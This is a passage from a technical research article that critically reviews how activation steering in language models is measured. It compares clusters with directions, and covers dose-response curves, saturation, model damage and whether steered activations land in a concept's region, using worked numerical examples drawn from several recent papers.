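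Many broad themes spanned several components. Shafran and colleagues took 670 components from the mixtures with about 8,000 components, found the three nearest neighbours of each by centroid, and asked a language model how many of those neighbours shared the component's theme. At least one did in 61 per cent of cases, at least two in 36, and all three in 20. For example, happiness and surprise had separate components within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Repeating the judgements with randomly chosen components in place of the neighbours would show how much of this agreement comes from closeness.

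These results suggest that themes occupy neighbourhoods in the space, but they don't suggest that a theme has a natural number of clusters. In Gemma's layer 18, the average squared error in reconstructing new activations fell from 5.43 with 1,000 components to 4.68 with 8,000 and 4.48 with 32,000. More components divided the space more finely, which would also happen in a space without gaps. K-means with the same number of centres had errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so variation within the components matters as well as their positions.

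Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the mixture isolates information that the model uses. In their RAVEL tasks, an intervention should change the continent, country or language that the model associates with an entity. In the MCQA task, it should change which position the model treats as holding the answer to a multiple-choice question. A learned mask selected the vectors on which to intervene. The table gives scores out of 100 for Gemma-2-2B:

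| Vectors available | Continent | Language | Country | MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids and loadings | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| Centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| One factor analyser for the whole space | same as the mixture | same | same | 35.0 |
| Principal components | 70.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 77.9 |

The RAVEL results don't favour clusters over directions. Centroids alone were enough, which Shafran and colleagues take to mean that regions capture these facts. But a single factor analyser did equally well, and it has only one centre and one set of directions, with no separate regions.

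On MCQA, removing the loadings halved the score, and a single factor analyser scored even lower. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need local structure. The conclusion would be stronger if the mask had been applied to a similar number of vectors in both models, but the single analyser had at most 50 loadings and the mixture had at least 2,600 vectors in total.

Principal components, the directions of greatest variation across the whole dataset, scored 77.9 on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama, 74.3 to 70.5. Directions shared by the whole space are therefore also enough to do most of this task.

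### Steering towards a centroid

Shafran and colleagues steered both models from the prompt "I think that", using 250 randomly chosen centroids or sparse-autoencoder features at each layer. A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and the score combined the two ratings. Centroids beat sparse-autoencoder features in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at layer 8. They also beat difference-of-means vectors in most settings, but did not beat prompting or a supervised steering method called ReFT-r1.

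The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly. Fluency was usually a little lower. In Gemma's later layer, it was 0.85 to 0.90 for centroids, compared with 1.00 for sparse-autoencoder features.

This comparison changed two things at once. The unit changed from a direction to a centroid, and the operation changed from addition to interpolation, which moves the activation part of the way towards the centroid. An additional experiment in the appendix tried all four combinations on Gemma's layer 18, with 100 features or centroids:

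| Unit | Addition | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Centroid, from the mixture with 32,000 components | 0.124 | 0.24 |

The advantage depends on both the unit and the operation. Centroids did worse than features under addition but better under interpolation, because interpolation helped centroids and slightly hurt features. When each unit is used with its better operation, centroids are ahead by 0.045. The standard error of each average is about 0.02, so this experiment alone gives only weak evidence that centroids are better.

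The experiment is also unfair to centroids when it adds them to activations. A centroid is a position that includes whatever all activations at that layer have in common, so adding it to an activation adds that common part a second time. A fairer version would add the centroid minus the overall mean. Interpolation is unfair to features instead, because a direction has no natural length and so doesn't specify a point to move towards.

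The centroids and features also represented different concepts. Each centroid was scored against a description of its component, and each feature against a description of that feature. A broad theme such as films may be easier to express after "I think that" than a narrow feature's concept.

A cleaner experiment would take one labelled concept, with mean *μ*₁ for the positives and *μ*₀ for the negatives, and compare addition, *h* + α(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀), with interpolation, (1 − α)*h* + α*μ*₁. When applied to the negatives, both operations move the average activation to the same point at any α. They differ only in that addition preserves the variation around that average, while interpolation shrinks it. A better result for interpolation would show that shrinking this variation helps. It still wouldn't prove that the readout is a region, since moving towards *μ*₁ also moves most activations along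 the concept's direction, and *μ*₁ itself may not be a typical activation.

### Why clusters do not prove a region

Two directions are enough to produce four clusters. Suppose a model represents whether a review is hostile by adding *u* = (4, 0) to the activation, and whether it is in French by adding *v* = (0, 3). Each feature is either fully on or fully off. Apart from a little noise, every activation then lies at one of four points:

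| Review | Position |
|---|---|
| Friendly, English | 0 = (0, 0) |
| Hostile, English | *u* = (4, 0) |
| Friendly, French | *v* = (0, 3) |
| Hostile, French | *u* + *v* = (4, 3) |

With enough examples of each kind, k-means finds the same four clusters every time, four Gaussians have a much higher held-out likelihood than one, and every review's neighbours share its labels. But the later layers could still compute hostility from the first coordinate alone, with no upper limit. The clusters exist because the features are on or off, so finding them doesn't show what the later layers would compute at (8, 0).

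Features of this kind are usually sparse, meaning that most texts don't activate them. If each feature is active in 10 per cent of reviews, independently of the other, 1,000 reviews contain about 810 at 0, 90 at *u*, 90 at *v* and only 10 at *u* + *v*. K-means could easily miss the smallest cluster, so the researcher should collect similar numbers of all four kinds of review.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, study a general model of this type, in which a document's embedding, a vector representing the whole text, is a sum of contributions from topics. Each contribution is a vector drawn from close to one topic's direction and multiplied by a random strength. In their simulation, the embeddings formed separate clumps when each document had five large contributions, but merged into one smooth cloud for each document when there were 500 small ones.

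From this model they derive the training objective of a sparse autoencoder. They assume that contributions are many and small, that each topic's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding then becomes *D* = *Wa* + noise, where the columns of *W* are topic directions and *a* lists their total strengths, none of them negative. With suitable priors, finding the most probable *a* means minimising

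|*D* − *Wa*|²/(2σ²) + β Σₖ *a*ₖ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets the penalty on large strengths. This is the usual reconstruction error plus the usual sparsity penalty.

Girrbach and Akata's derivation doesn't support their conclusion that the features are thematic components rather than steerable directions. In their model, increasing a topic's strength moves the embedding in a straight line along the topic's direction, and they describe the model as an instance of the linear representation hypothesis. The same objective follows from a model without topics, in which each *a*ₖ has its own exponential distribution. Most importantly, the derivation describes how embeddings arise and leaves out later layers, so it cannot be used to predict how a language model would respond to steering.

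Girrbach and Akata mainly evaluate how coherent and diverse the resulting topics are, on both text and images. They also use the method to compare image datasets and to trace changing themes in Japanese woodblock prints. These are good reasons to use sparse autoencoders to explore a dataset, but evidence about steering would have to come from interventions. They cite earlier work on the failures of steering.

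### Comparing displacements between contexts

In a more informative test, the researcher subtracts the mean activation without the concept from the mean activation with it, separately for each context. In the four-cluster example, the displacement from friendly to hostile is (4, 0) in both English and French, so one fixed vector moves each friendly cluster onto its hostile counterpart.

Suppose hostile French reviews lie at (1, 6) instead. The French displacement becomes (1, 3), and its cosine similarity with the English one is only 0.32. Adding the average displacement, (2.5, 1.5), moves the English cluster to (2.5, 1.5) and the French one to (2.5, 4.5). Each ends up 2.1 units from the natural hostile examples in its own language.

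A concept can still be a direction if the displacement changes between contexts. In this second version, the first coordinate is 0 for both friendly clusters and 4 and 1 for the hostile ones, so the later layers could read hostility from it. The changing displacement shows that no single vector reproduces the natural difference in every context. A constant displacement doesn't prove that the concept is a direction either, because it is measured only between places where natural examples occur, and the concept could disappear at twice that displacement.

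Noise makes displacements look more different than they are. If activations vary independently with standard deviation 1 in *d* dimensions, and each mean comes from *n* examples, two estimates of the same displacement *u* have a cosine similarity of roughly

|*u*|²/(|*u*|² + 2*d*/*n*).

Sampling noise lowers the cosine similarity between two independent estimates of the same displacement. For a displacement of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions, with unit variance in each dimension and 100 examples per mean, the expected similarity is only about 0.55. Researchers should therefore compare the similarity between contexts with the similarity between two independent samples from the same context. They should also compare lengths, since parallel displacements of different lengths need different steering strengths.

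### Local and global steering vectors

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, ran a version of this test at layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their main example was corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. They used k-means to divide the negative activations into clusters, then computed a separate steering vector from each cluster to the corresponding positives. They report that these local vectors deviate substantially from the global one in cosine similarity and form their own groups away from it. They found clearer grouping for four behaviours, including corrigibility and power-seeking, than for four writing styles, such as humour and sadness.

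Some of the displacement's apparent dependence on context could come from how the clusters were formed. Suppose that, in a coordinate unrelated to the concept, half the variance is shared by the two members of a pair and half is independent. In a cluster whose negatives average 2 in that coordinate, the matching positives average only 1, so the local vector has a component of −1 in a coordinate the concept doesn't affect. Clustering by topic would avoid this bias, as would clustering the midpoints of the pairs if positives and negatives vary equally.

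The format of the questions could also explain the grouping. For the behaviours, each question had options A and B, and Raval and colleagues shuffled which one matched the behaviour. If the activations also encode the chosen letter, the displacement is *u* + *g* when A matches and *u* − *g* when B matches, where *u* is the effect of the behaviour and *g* is the effect of choosing A instead of B. If *g* is at right angles to *u* and twice as long, the cosine similarity is 0.45 between each local vector and the global vector, and −0.6 between the two local vectors, even though the displacement is always *u* when the letter is held fixed. An effect of the letter would also explain why the grouping was weaker for writing styles, which had no answer letters.

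The proposed method, Curveball steering, allows the displacement to vary. It maps activations into about 20 curved coordinates using kernel principal component analysis, a non-linear way of finding the main patterns of variation. It then adds a fixed vector in those coordinates, maps the result back, and adds back whatever the mapping left out. The same vector in the curved coordinates can therefore produce different displacements in activation space.

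The method did better than linear steering in seven of eight combinations of model and behaviour. In Llama, it raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by 47 points, compared with 16 for linear steering. The exception was corrigibility in Llama, where it gained 17 points and linear steering gained 21. This was also the paper's main example of local vectors diverging from the global one, so the divergence did not predict where a curved method would help. For writing styles, the method did better in only three of eight combinations and tied in one. It raised the rudeness score in Llama by 26 points, compared with 86 for linear steering.

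Raval and colleagues offer a second argument that activation space is curved. They trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. For each pair of compressed points, they found the path along which the reconstruction moves the least, then divided the distance it moves by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They interpret ratios far above 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But a network that reconstructed activations by multiplying every compressed coordinate by 5 would give a ratio of 5 for every pair, even though the space would be flat. The ratio would have to be corrected for this stretching to measure curvature.

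Finally, Raval and colleagues checked the steered models with linear classifiers, trained to recognise each behaviour or style from last-layer activations at the last token of the model's response. They report that the classifiers' scores behaved similarly to ratings by a language model. This supports the claim that steering changed what the model wrote, but it does not show that the activation reached the target region at layer 10, where the steering took place. By the last token, the classifier's input also reflects the text the model has already written. And a linear classifier's score can keep rising after an activation has passed through the region and left it.

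## Testing whether the concept grows steadily along the direction

If a concept is direction-defined, moving an activation further along *v* never weakens the concept. Researchers can test this on natural activations by comparing how strongly each text expresses the concept with how far its activation lies along *v*. They can also steer activations by increasing amounts and measure the model's behaviour. They learn more about the readout from steering, because it can move activations further along *v* than any natural text does.

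### Graded labels on natural data

Suppose readers grade the hostility of film reviews from 0 to 10. The test on natural data has four steps:

1. Compute *v* from one set of reviews, then measure *v*·*h*, the projection, for each review in a second set.
2. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between projections and grades. It is 1 if both put the reviews in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.
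3. Fit an isotonic regression, which is the never-decreasing curve that predicts grades from projections with the smallest squared error. Compare its error on a third set of reviews with that of a curve that is free to fall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within groups of reviews whose activations are similar apart from their projections.

A high rank correlation does not prove that a concept grows steadily along a direction. Suppose a researcher sorts the reviews by projection into five equal bins, with average hostility grades of 3, 4, 6, 7 and 5. The rank correlation across the bins is 0.7, even though hostility falls in the last bin. Isotonic regression replaces the 7 and the 5 with their average, 6, and the resulting curve still explains 80 per cent of the variation between bins. If a free curve also predicts new reviews better than the isotonic curve, hostility does not grow steadily along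 this *v*.

The groups in step 4 help the researcher detect a vector that tracks something other than the concept. Suppose three reviews by ordinary viewers have projections of 1, 2 and 3 and grades of 3, 2 and 1, while three by professional critics have projections of 5, 6 and 7 and grades of 6, 5 and 4. The overall rank correlation is 0.54, but within each group it is −1. The overall correlation is positive only because the vector separates critics from viewers and the critics are more hostile. To find such groups without knowing who wrote each review, the researcher can remove each activation's component along *v* and cluster what remains.

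This test can't detect the disc in the original two-dimensional example. Every positive has a higher projection than every negative, so a never-decreasing curve fits perfectly. Grouping by the second coordinate doesn't help, because the activations with *y* above 1 or below −1 are all negative, and a group with only one grade has no trend to measure.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses Spearman's correlation to check whether a one-dimensional projection of a model's activations keeps numbers in order. Some of its projections come from partial least squares, which finds directions in the activations that vary with the labels. Because the fit uses the labels, a fair test has to measure the correlation on numbers left out of it.

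*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) uses partial least squares to find directions that predict quantities such as a person's year of birth. Changing activations along single directions produced corresponding changes in the model's answers. It also had large side effects, which suggest that some directions encode numeric ranges in general. Steady growth along a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction is specific to one concept.

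### Sweeping the steering strength

To test the readout, a researcher adds α*v* to many starting activations, using both positive and negative values of α, and measures the concept in the output each time. This gives one dose-response curve for each starting activation. If the concept is direction-defined, none of the curves should fall as α increases, apart from measurement noise.

In the two-dimensional example, the result depends a lot on what the researcher measures. The probe score in this table is the first coordinate minus the threshold of 1.5. The last row averages over all the negatives, whose second coordinates are spread evenly from −2 to 2.

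| Steering strength α | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, from (0, 0) or (0, 2) | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Inside the disc, from (0, 0) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Inside the disc, from (0, 2) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Share of all starts inside the disc | 0% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

The probe score rises without limit from both starts, although the activation that starts at (0, 2) never enters the disc. At α = 1, steering works fully from half the starts and not at all from the others, so the average of 50 per cent does not mean that it half works everywhere. The steps between strengths also have to be small. From (0, 0), the activation is in the disc only for α between 2/3 and 4/3, so a sweep that tried only 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would miss it.

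The average score can rise steadily while many of the individual curves fall. Suppose that at strengths 0, 1 and 2 the concept scores 0, 4 and 2 from half the starts, and 0, 2 and 6 from the other half. The averages are 0, 3 and 4, which suggests a direction, although in half the cases the concept weakened between strengths 1 and 2.

Steering strength, α, also needs a unit that is comparable across layers and models, because the typical length of an activation varies widely between them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses α as a fraction of the length of the activation being steered and sweeps it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Longer activations then move further at the same α, so a researcher looking for the edge of a region should also record the actual distance moved.

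*Genesis Steering* (2026) is a good example of how to report results. Its tables give the rate of the target behaviour at each dose, with a standard error over 100 prompts, alongside the shares of degenerate and off-topic responses. The experimenters also looked for the lowest dose that cleanly changed each prompt's response to the target behaviour, which keeps differences between prompts visible.

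*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) measures sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, across positive and negative coefficients and compares the curves with those of ten random vectors. In a Gemma model, vectors for critical personas reduced sycophancy more than the random vectors did, starting at a coefficient of 1,000, with the largest gap at 2,000. The plots leave out conditions where the output had degraded, which keeps gibberish out of the sycophancy rate but may also remove the part of the curve where a region would end.

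The response to steering strength can differ even between traits of one model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three response curves among five traits. Autonomy and deference grew with strength until they collapsed abruptly. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a different stable behaviour at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's habit of asking the user but did not replace it with another action. Probe quality did not predict the shape of the curve. Steering failed for risk calibration, whose probe explained 79.5 per cent of the variation in its labels, but succeeded for deference, whose probe explained 73.7 per cent.

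### What a fitted slope conceals

Many studies reduce the curve to one number. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference at each strength. The logit difference is the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the opposite answer. Braun used the same slope, with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Bhattarai and Alhanai also used it to measure steerability, which they correlated with class separation.

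Very different curves can have the same slope. With Braun's seven strengths, each of these has a slope of exactly 2:

| Steering strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Turns back beyond ±1 | −1 | −4.5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Responds only to negative strengths | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We would expect the second curve if the concept were a region. In the third, steering towards the concept has no effect. An average slope of 2 could also come from half the prompts having a slope of 5 and the other half a slope of −1. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* acknowledges that averaging loses information about individual prompts, and examines them separately. Braun reports both the slope and the share of prompts on which steering backfires.

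A logit difference can also keep growing after the generated text stops being useful. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the completions were often incoherent or off topic.

The slope also depends on the range of strengths tested. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) uses two terms from pharmacology to explain why. Potency refers to the dose at which a drug produces half of its maximum effect, and efficacy refers to the size of that maximum. If two steering vectors have the same maximum effect but reach half of it at strengths of 1 and 4, a sweep from 0 to 2 would make the second look much weaker.

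Pinto steered six models both in ordinary chat and as agents that call tools over several turns. The tests covered eight combinations of model and goal, with about 200 items in each. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the responses in each setting and compared the steering strengths at the two midpoints. In Llama 3.1 8B, the midpoint was 4.84 in chat and 5.85 as an agent, so the agent needed stronger steering. In Qwen2.5 7B, with the goal of inducing the behaviour, the midpoint was lower for the agent, at 20.6 compared with 33.0 in chat. The fitted maximum effects in the two settings differed by no more than 0.012 in the five combinations where Pinto compared them.

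An earlier measure, the effect on the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same dose, did not show this pattern. For the same Qwen vector, the ratio ranged from 10.05 at one dose to 0.835 at another. At one dose each, Llama and Qwen had nearly equal ratios, 1.00 and 1.04, even though their midpoints had moved in opposite directions. Only the Llama results suggest that the required dose increases, and the confidence interval for that increase includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. The variation in the ratio doesn't depend on that result.

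### Falling curves from a linear readout

A falling curve may seem like strong evidence for a region, but a linear readout can produce one if the researcher tracks a single word. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified model that gives each token *z* a score *w*_z·*h* and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Steering by α*v* adds α*M*(*z*) to the score, where *M*(*z*) = *w*_z·*v*. The token's new probability is

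*p*_α(*z*) = *p*(*z*)e^(α*M*(*z*)) / Σ *p*(*z*′)e^(α*M*(*z*′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens *z*′.

The probability of *z* rises with α as long as *M*(*z*) is above the average *M* across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average grows with α, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with a higher *M*. As α increases, the probability always rises for tokens with the highest *M* and always falls for those with the lowest. For every other token, it peaks at some α and then declines.

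Consider a vocabulary of three words, where *M* is 1 for "bad", 2 for "awful" and −1 for "fine":

| Steering strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| "awful" | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| "fine" | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Either hostile word | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If "awful" replaces "bad" at high strengths, a researcher who tracked only "bad" would wrongly conclude that hostility had disappeared. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept's tokens always increases with strength, along an S-shaped curve. Their proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. The proof covers only what a linear readout would do, so it isn't evidence that real readouts are linear.

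They tested the predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network to Qwen3 8B, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. They plotted the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at α = 200. Most of these probabilities peaked at a smaller α and then declined, while a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. When they steered early layers, fewer of the tokens were related to the concept.

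For the concept as a whole, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength. A language model judged whether each completion expressed the concept, and the share of positive judgments mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, though true more often than false. In some cases punctuation became the most likely output and the concept faded.

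Another dip came from the judge's mistakes. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose, fell and rose again. It first rose because the judge wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed much of that early peak. Researchers should therefore read some of the outputs on both sides of a dip before interpreting it as the edge of a region.

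### Saturation through normalisation

A curve may also flatten because each layer rescales its input. Suppose an activation has 10 units at right angles to *v* and none along it, and *v* has length 1. After steering by α, the share of the activation's length that lies along *v* is

α/√(α² + 10²).

This value is 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97 at strengths of 10, 20 and 40. Doubling the strength from 20 to 40 adds only 0.08, so even a linear readout of the rescaled activation would level off.

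Rescaling can even make the curve fall slightly if the steering vector and the readout point in different directions. Suppose the activation starts at (0, 10), steering moves it along (1, 0), and the readout weights the two rescaled coordinates by 0.8 and 0.6. The readout starts at 0.6, reaches 1 at a strength of about 13.3, then falls to 0.92 at a strength of 40 and approaches 0.8 beyond that. It falls because it depends only on the activation's angle, and steering has moved past the angle where the readout is highest, even though this example has no bounded region.

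Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this result for transformers. If a researcher adds the same vector at every token position and keeps increasing its strength, the output approaches a limit that depends only on the vector, whatever the prompt. In their experiments, the model's error at predicting ordinary text grew roughly as α² when α was near zero and levelled off when α was large. A plateau in the concept score therefore doesn't show that the concept has a maximum. To help identify this kind of saturation, a researcher can check whether different prompts give almost the same output distribution at the plateau.

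*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a loss of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those for neighbouring layers. Inserting a vector after layer 25's input normalisation instead of before it restored most of the lost performance.

Researchers can separate the effects of angle and length by repeating the sweep with the activation's length held fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares additive steering with a rotation to the same angle. At high strengths, keeping the length fixed could make the model much worse at predicting text and answering exam questions, while additive steering often preserved more ability. The increase in length therefore does not explain all the damage from steering.

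### Damage to the model's general ability

If steering stops a model from writing coherent sentences, the model can't write a coherent hostile review either. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, show how closely loss of coherence and loss of the target trait can be linked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance.

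Trait scores typically rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly formatting styles, benefited from stronger steering. For most of the others, a line fitted over the whole range sloped downwards, which would make steering look counterproductive even though small coefficients had worked.

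We would expect the inverted U if the concept were a region, but the loss of coherence could also have caused it. The scoring rule may also affect the shape of the curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, and mostly found S-shaped curves. Bas and Novak gave their judge a detailed description of each trait, and nonsense would probably not match it.

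For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that scores kept improving up to higher coefficients when they built the vectors from more examples. Better estimates of the direction may explain this. But the difference between the class means also shrank as they added examples, so if they didn't rescale the vectors, the same coefficient moved activations less far. Plotting the scores against the distance moved would show whether they also peaked at a greater distance.

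In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the concept and the damage from steering separately. For each prompt they take two fixed completions, such as a hostile and a friendly review. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the hostile completion's probability to the friendly one's. Utility is the log-odds that the model produces either of them. If both completions are already unlikely and steering makes each 100 times less likely, preference stays the same while utility drops by about 4.6.

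They measured both quantities in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, on datasets about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. Preference changed almost linearly with strength at first, then nonlinearly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides. Measuring the two separately makes it easier to tell whether the concept was lost or the model was damaged, but it assumes that damage affects both completions equally. If damage instead leaves the two completions equally unlikely, preference shrinks as well.

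Xu and colleagues explain the curves by assuming that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers process activations less reliably as they move away from it. They model preference as

(*a*α + *c*)*D*(α) + *b*, where *D*(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/*L*)^(−*q*).

Here *a* is the effect of steering per unit of strength, *c* depends on the starting activation, *b* is a constant offset, and *D* is the validity decay. Validity is highest at strength α₀, and *L* and *q* control how quickly it declines. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of α₀, *L* and *q*. For difference-of-means vectors, this formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in preference.

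The close fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because the formula has nine adjustable constants and can describe almost any outcome at large strengths. Preference keeps growing if *q* is below ½, levels off if *q* is exactly ½, and eventually returns towards *b* if *q* is above ½. The researchers also estimated *D* from the output curves, without measuring how far activations were from natural ones.

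The fits also did not always carry over to new prompts. When Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to training prompts in Gemma and applied them to test prompts, the share of variation explained was 0.99 for power-seeking, 0.75 for the ten concepts and −0.14 for psychopathy. A negative value means the curve predicted worse than the test average would have. On psychopathy, the difference-of-means vector raised accuracy only from 50 to 53 per cent, so there may have been little effect for the curve to predict.

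A fitted curve can be badly wrong once most outputs are incoherent, as one of Pinto's cases shows. In OLMo 2 7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to −0.005 at a dose of 43. Only 23 per cent of outputs were coherent at a dose of 30, and 1 per cent at 43. The fitted curve placed the agent's midpoint 20.4 units above the chat midpoint, but the agent's responses actually crossed the halfway level at a dose 3.6 units below that for chat. Pinto excluded the case from the main conclusions.

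### How large a change each direction needs

Dose-response curves can also show how far an activation has to move in different directions before the model responds. Experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B compared difference-of-means vectors with random directions. The difference-of-means vectors contrasted English with Mandarin, Python with Haskell, and male with female, using 30 matched prompts on each side. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts.

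The experimenters rotated the last token's activation at an early layer, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Difference-of-means vectors had an effect at much smaller angles than random directions did. Sparse-autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. The pattern was the same when the experimenters added vectors without fixing the length, so changes in length do not explain it.

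This is good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to those contrasts. But the measurement includes any change in the later activation, whether or not it makes the concept stronger. Either a concept direction or a vector leading into a nearby region could produce an early response. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80 per cent after a rotation of roughly 20 degrees, so a large response doesn't imply that the concept keeps growing.

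### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher who finds a flat or falling curve can use further measurements to narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | What to measure | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between words | total probability of all words for the concept | the total keeps rising while one word falls |
| Judge error | human labels, or a judge with clearer instructions | the dip shrinks or disappears |
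| Normalisation | the component along *v* after rescaling | the concept levels off as this component does |
| General damage | coherence and accuracy on unrelated questions | both fall at the same strengths as the concept |
| A bounded region | the concept score while coherence remains high | the concept falls at strengths that depend on the start |

Several causes can act at once, so the last row needs a more specific test. In the two-dimensional example, an activation that starts at (−3, 0) enters the disc at a steering strength of 5/3 and leaves at 7/3, both exactly 1 higher than for a start at (0, 0). If the decline came from the size of the added vector alone, it would begin at about the same strength from both starts. The researcher can therefore choose activations that start at different distances along *v* but have similar remaining coordinates, and check whether the declines begin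 at the same steering strength or at the same final position.

Results that line up by final position do not prove that the concept is a region, because damage and normalisation can also depend on where the activation ends up. The case for a region is stronger if the text remains coherent and adding a vector at right angles to *v* also removes the concept, since such a vector cannot remove a concept defined by a direction.

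## Measuring whether steered activations reach the target region

The landing rate is the share of steered activations that fall inside the target region, the part of activation space that natural examples of the concept occupy at the same layer and token position. It directly measures where steering puts activations, whereas a dose-response curve records only what the model does afterwards. The rate depends heavily on what counts as inside, and some common criteria are met whether or not the activation has reached the region.

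### The procedure

Suppose the concept is hostility in film reviews, and the data are matched pairs of hostile and friendly reviews, divided into three portions.

1. Choose a layer and token position. Fit the steering vector and the centre and shape of the region to the first portion.
2. Set the boundary so that 95 per cent of the hostile reviews in the second portion pass.
3. Check that about 95 per cent of the hostile reviews in the third portion also pass, and record how many of the friendly ones pass without steering.
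4. Steer the friendly reviews in the third portion and record the share that passes at each strength.
5. Keep the text fixed and repeat the measurement at later layers, fitting a new region at each.

The last step matters because later layers may move a steered activation. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that successive layers push disturbed activations back into natural basins, and that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. If so, an activation that misses the region at the steered layer could enter it a few layers later, or return to where the negatives are.

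One comparison is to steer with a random vector of the same length. If the landing rate is the same, the criterion isn't responding to the concept. This control is needed even when steering produces the intended behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector, because many different interventions have indistinguishable effects. A second comparison is to move each activation part of the way to the region's centroid, the mean of the natural positives.

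The most demanding test compares the steered activation with the real activation of the matched sentence. If the friendly review says "gripping", the researcher runs the version that says "dull" and records its activation at the same position. In the original two-dimensional example, suppose the friendly review is at (0, 2) and its hostile counterpart is at (3, 0.8). The difference between them is (3, −1.2), but the difference-of-means vector is (3, 0). Steering therefore reduces the distance to the counterpart from 3.2 to 1.2, and the remaining error is entirely in the second coordinate.

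### Addition and interpolation in two dimensions

Moving (0, 2) 80 per cent of the way towards (3, 0) gives

0.2 × (0, 2) + 0.8 × (3, 0) = (2.4, 0.4).

This point is 0.72 from the centre of the disc, so it lands inside. Adding 0.8 times the difference of means gives (2.4, 2), which is 2.1 from the centre and outside the disc. The table shows the landing rate over all the negatives, whose second coordinates are spread evenly from −2 to 2.

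| Steering strength α | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% | 22% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Interpolation | 0% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Interpolation gives a much better landing rate, but it also moves the activations closer together. At α = 0.8 they all lie on a line from (2.4, −0.4) to (2.4, 0.4), and at α = 1 they are all at (3, 0). Every activation is inside the disc, but the group is distributed very differently from the natural positives, which fill the disc. The landing rate doesn't reflect this difference because each activation is checked separately.

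### Matching the means

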